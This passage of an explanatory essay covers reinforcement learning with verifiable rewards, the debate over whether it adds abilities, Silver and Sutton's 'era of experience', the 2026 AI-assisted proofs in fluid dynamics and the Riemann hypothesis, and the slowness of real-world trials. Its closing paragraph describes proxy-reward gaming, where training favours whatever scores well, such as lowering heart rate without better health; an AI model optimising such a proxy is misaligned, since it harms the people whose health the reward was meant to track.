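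Prompts can make the problem harder, because the user chooses the topic and the model can't keep to topics where it is unlikely to make errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that their learner still succeeds with prompts if every prompt has infinitely many continuations in every candidate language. But they also describe two candidate languages that both contain every string beginning with "a". Of the strings beginning with "b", one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. A learner that has seen only strings beginning with "a" can't tell how to continue "b", however many examples it has seen.

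A model asked for a stranger's birthday is in much the same position, however many other birthdays it has seen. The learner in the game has to answer anyway, but a deployed model can decline or look up the date. For code and proofs, a checker can supply the correctness labels that the training text lacks.

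## Training on the results of a model's own attempts

Suppose 60 of 100 recipe writers say to knead the dough for two minutes, which is wrong, and 40 say ten, which is correct. Next-token training settles at a probability of 0.4 for "ten". The developer then has the model write recipes, has a kitchen bake each one, and rewards the model when the bread is good. Only the ten-minute loaves succeed, so this training raises the probability of "ten", which can approach 1 even though most of the text gives the wrong time.

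Developers mostly use this method for mathematics and programming, where a checker can compare an answer with a known solution or run a program's tests within seconds. Testing a recipe by baking it is much slower. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### One update

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program then scores each attempt relative to the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula

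score = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A success scores 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and a failure scores −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

The program next treats each attempt like a text in a corpus. It calculates the adjustments that next-token training would make and multiplies them by the attempt's score. This makes the tokens of the two successes more probable and those of the six failures less probable. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

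The scores depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Successes in eight attempts | Score of a success | Score of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Cai and colleagues point out that a model learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

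A corpus contains text that people wrote, usually without a reliable label for whether it worked. The checker's rewards show whether the model's own text worked in situations the model reached, so they can correct the errors that compound when a model copies. They also rule out possibilities, as the invalid examples did in the even-number game.

But the rewards provide very little information for the amount of text generated, since an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens and receive only a single 1 or 0. When a quarter of attempts succeed, that result carries about 0.8 bits, whereas next-token training has a target at every token. This version of the method also gives every token in an attempt the same score. If a successful proof includes a mistake that the model later corrects, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

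### Success within many attempts

Reinforcement learning makes models better at the tasks it rewards, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes models use existing ones more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

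Suppose a base model solves problems A and B in 5% of attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared models with between 7 and 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of quantitative questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

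Base models could already solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. In one run, the first-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell. Loss of variety explains only part of the fall, because raising the temperature until the trained model's output was as unpredictable as the base model's didn't close the gap between the two models.

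By contrast, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions added abilities that training on a model's own attempts did not.

### Replies

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and reports that by this measure reinforcement learning helps at every number of attempts.

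Lucky guesses can't fully explain this, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. For the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model more reliable at the small steps that make up long solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem 12% of the time. Training only made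 the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model now solves a problem it almost never solved before. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a new ability.

### The evidence of 2026

Most of the newer experiments on small models support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which isn't very surprising, since 23.5% of its single attempts at them succeeded. In a separate experiment, much of the early gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. Another 2,000 training steps then raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when marking ignored the format, so longer training can have effects that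 short runs don't.

*What Broke & Why* reports the same crossing in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt and by about 4.8 with four to 16 attempts, but the base model did better with 64. The result comes from a single model after only 200 steps of training.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a stricter definition of new knowledge. A gain counts only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. The attempts must finish because base models often run out of their allowed tokens, and a model that learns to answer in time can look as if it had learned mathematics. Eight attempts are few enough that a problem the base model solves one time in ten would still count as out of its reach 43% of the time. The test should therefore overstate new knowledge, yet the paper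 still concludes that reinforcement learning rarely extends what a model can solve.

If training only makes existing answers more frequent, the same benefit should be possible without a checker. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du, who raised the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power and sampled from the resulting distribution. On one mathematics test, this did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. The paper itself traces the gain in one trained model to a few decisions that the base model would not have made.

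Like a low temperature, sharpening a model's probabilities in this way favours the most common answer even when that answer is wrong. In the kneading example, only a test of the bread favours ten minutes. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with rewarding correct answers on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Sharpening gave limited gains in mathematics, while rewarding correct answers gave larger and more stable ones. The checker therefore supplies information that the model's own probabilities lack, even when the model could already produce every correct answer.

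Cai and colleagues extended what models could solve by adding a teacher model's solutions to the training. They first gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, 10 that it could barely solve and 10 that it couldn't, before ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. With reinforcement learning alone, it was 0.5 points lower. The models got the new methods from the teacher's text, and training on their own attempts made those methods reliable.

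A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This fits the group scores, which only work if the model succeeds at least occasionally. It remains unclear how far any of these results apply to the leading models, because their developers can train for much longer on many more kinds of task, and outsiders can't sample from the base models to make the comparison. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training, or tasks in which a model acts and sees what happens, would change their result.

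### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), expect learning by acting to overtake learning from text. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, a program that beat leading players of the board game Go. He and Sutton think developers have nearly used up the human writing that can still improve a strong model, and that this writing can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. A system that learns continually from its own actions produces more advanced data as it improves.

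Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also object to rewards that come from people judging an action in advance. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it will mark down a good idea that the expert doesn't recognise, so the model can't surpass the expert. Preference training has the same weakness when raters judge recipes without baking them. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. Human feedback can be grounded in this sense, as when someone eats the cake and says whether it was tasty.

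The general argument is strong, but the claim that human data imposes a ceiling needs qualifying. A model can already outperform its individual sources by pooling their knowledge, as the chess models did. AlphaProof also began with human proofs, and Silver and Sutton accept that training on human text gave models a breadth that earlier reinforcement learning lacked.

Sutton went further in a June 2025 lecture, predicting that people would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation", according to the National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, and founded Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning while it runs, on about 20 watts, roughly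 the power a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas.

That same week Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that current models reproduce human knowledge and can't discover any themselves, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. He said that they lack goals and rewards, and so can't check what is true. This describes base models well but fits the leading models of 2026 less well, because their developers also train them with rewards, some of which come from checkers. His complaint that models stop learning once they are in use applies to both.

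### The proofs of 2026

Two months later, AI systems began to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that it could when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof.

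Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released related results that day. On November 20 they published a proof of blowup without an outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Alpöge also released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. All of these proofs have versions in Lean.

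Much of the material came from published mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that Alpöge and Buckmaster's September work extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples, which the slower parts of the flow then amplify. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed an outside force that wasn't perfectly smooth, and the new work removed that limitation. Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the November proof for Navier–Stokes also followed a route that experts had thought might work. The route is to construct an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

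The Riemann proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps 14 components of the proof, several of which rely on deep existing theories, such as Galois representations and automorphic forms. A model with no human mathematics in its training would have had to reinvent Stepanov's argument and these theories.

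The amount of human guidance varied greatly. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster worked on the fluid equations for almost a year with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge found a simple setting in which two ideas worked together and steered Claude towards a similar situation for prime numbers. Claude then proposed a crucial step, a chain of transformations whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study. It also did much of the work in areas that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

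OpenAI's agents had less guidance, but the company began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the famous problems, which is useful information in itself. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and writes that he got no answer at the time. OpenAI has since denied seeing the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the model. The dispute matters here because using a method from the training data would count as replicating text rather than discovering the method.

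Search clearly contributed to the September proof. The agents needed about 88 hours, and thousands of them could pursue different ideas at once. When someone can recognise a correct proof, one success in 10,000 attempts is enough. Yue and colleagues used success within many attempts only to measure a model's limits, but making many attempts is then also a practical way to use the model. For such problems, narrowing a model's range to improve its first attempt could be a mistake.

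Lean's contribution is the best documented. OpenAI's formal version took another 17 hours after the agents had found the argument, so Lean mostly confirmed a finished proof. Lean was far more important for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. A written version had exceeded 250,000 pages.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also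 used an independent program to check all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

The checker can establish that the tokens form a valid proof before anyone understands why it succeeds, and people have to work that out afterwards. Tao ranked the three November results by how well mathematicians understood them, with the Euler proof first and the Riemann proof last. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, still relied on 13 unproved assumptions for the central estimate.

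Less is publicly known about what training contributed than about the other factors. OpenAI mentioned a "step change" in its internal model's performance but didn't show what caused it. Reinforcement learning with checkers is probably part of the explanation, since long proofs require reliable steps and the ability to recover from dead ends. But no outsider has compared these models with their base models on the same problems, so we can't tell from the proofs whether training added new abilities.

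### What the proofs imply

These results contradict Collins and Thorne's claim that models improve only as human writing improves, since no human writing contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to reproduce. They could reply that the methods came from human writing and that Alpöge chose the direction. Both points are true, but they also apply to most mathematicians, whose new theorems depend on older ones and on advice from colleagues. Because a proof contains everything needed to check it, the results don't affect their narrower argument about tacit knowledge, which they based on physicists' private conversations and on a laser that couldn't be built from its circuit diagram alone.

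Silver and Sutton's prediction held up better. They expected systems to go beyond existing knowledge in fields with grounded rewards, and a proof checker gives a very clear reward. Sutton's stronger claim, that systems of the current kind can't discover knowledge, is hard to reconcile with the proofs. If the agents' weights stayed fixed during the 88 hours, as is usual when a model is in use, the agents also made the discovery without the continual learning that Oak Lab wants to build. Human text was also more than a starting point, since the proofs draw on specialised theories from across the literature.

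### Slow, costly and unclear results

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because attempts are quick and failures harmless. A bakery with 1,000 ovens, each baking six loaves a day, would take about 46 years to bake one loaf for each of AlphaProof's hundred million proofs. A model that practises in the physical world therefore has to learn from far fewer attempts.

Robots can learn from their own attempts when people give them a good start. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot-control model that improved through a method called Recap. The model first learned from human demonstrations. Robots then attempted tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People recorded whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes took over when a robot went wrong, much as the expert does in DAgger. A second network learned to predict how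 close a robot was to finishing, and training favoured actions that brought the robot closer than predicted.

On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Having only one result for a long attempt was less of a problem because the prediction network could evaluate individual actions along the way. But people still had to provide demonstrations, corrections and judgments for each task, so the robots weren't learning from their own trials alone.

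Simulators let models make many attempts quickly again, and much of the earlier success of reinforcement learning came from games and simulations. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that those systems didn't progress to open-ended problems in the real world. A simulator contains only what its builders knew to include. If nobody knew that a laser would fail when one of its leads was too long, a simulated laser would work with a long lead, and a model could practise on it forever without learning that a real one would fail.

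A laboratory experiment may take weeks and use up expensive material, and it may fail because of a contaminated sample rather than a bad idea. Silver and Sutton expect drug development to remain slow because trials of new drugs can't be completed overnight. They suggest that such delays could naturally limit how fast AI improves itself.

Clinical care is harder still. The scores in the update above come from comparing eight attempts at the same problem from the same starting point, but a doctor can't give one patient eight treatments and restore the patient's original condition after each. Doctors also can't ethically try treatments they expect to fail. Results may take years, and a patient who recovers might have done so without the treatment. To show reliably that a treatment raises the recovery rate from 70% to 75%, a trial needs about 1,250 patients in each group by the usual statistical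 standards. Such a trial compares only two options, whereas a programming model can test thousands of choices in an afternoon.

Training can reward measurements that are available sooner than the outcome that matters. For a health assistant, Silver and Sutton suggest combining resting heart rate, sleep and activity. But training makes whatever scores well more frequent, and a drug can lower someone's heart rate without making them healthier. Silver and Sutton also propose adjusting the reward when users report dissatisfaction, which should catch some of these failures. This adjustment won't catch a treatment that makes patients feel better this month but harms them ten years later, because the harm won't appear in heart rate data or patients' reports in time.
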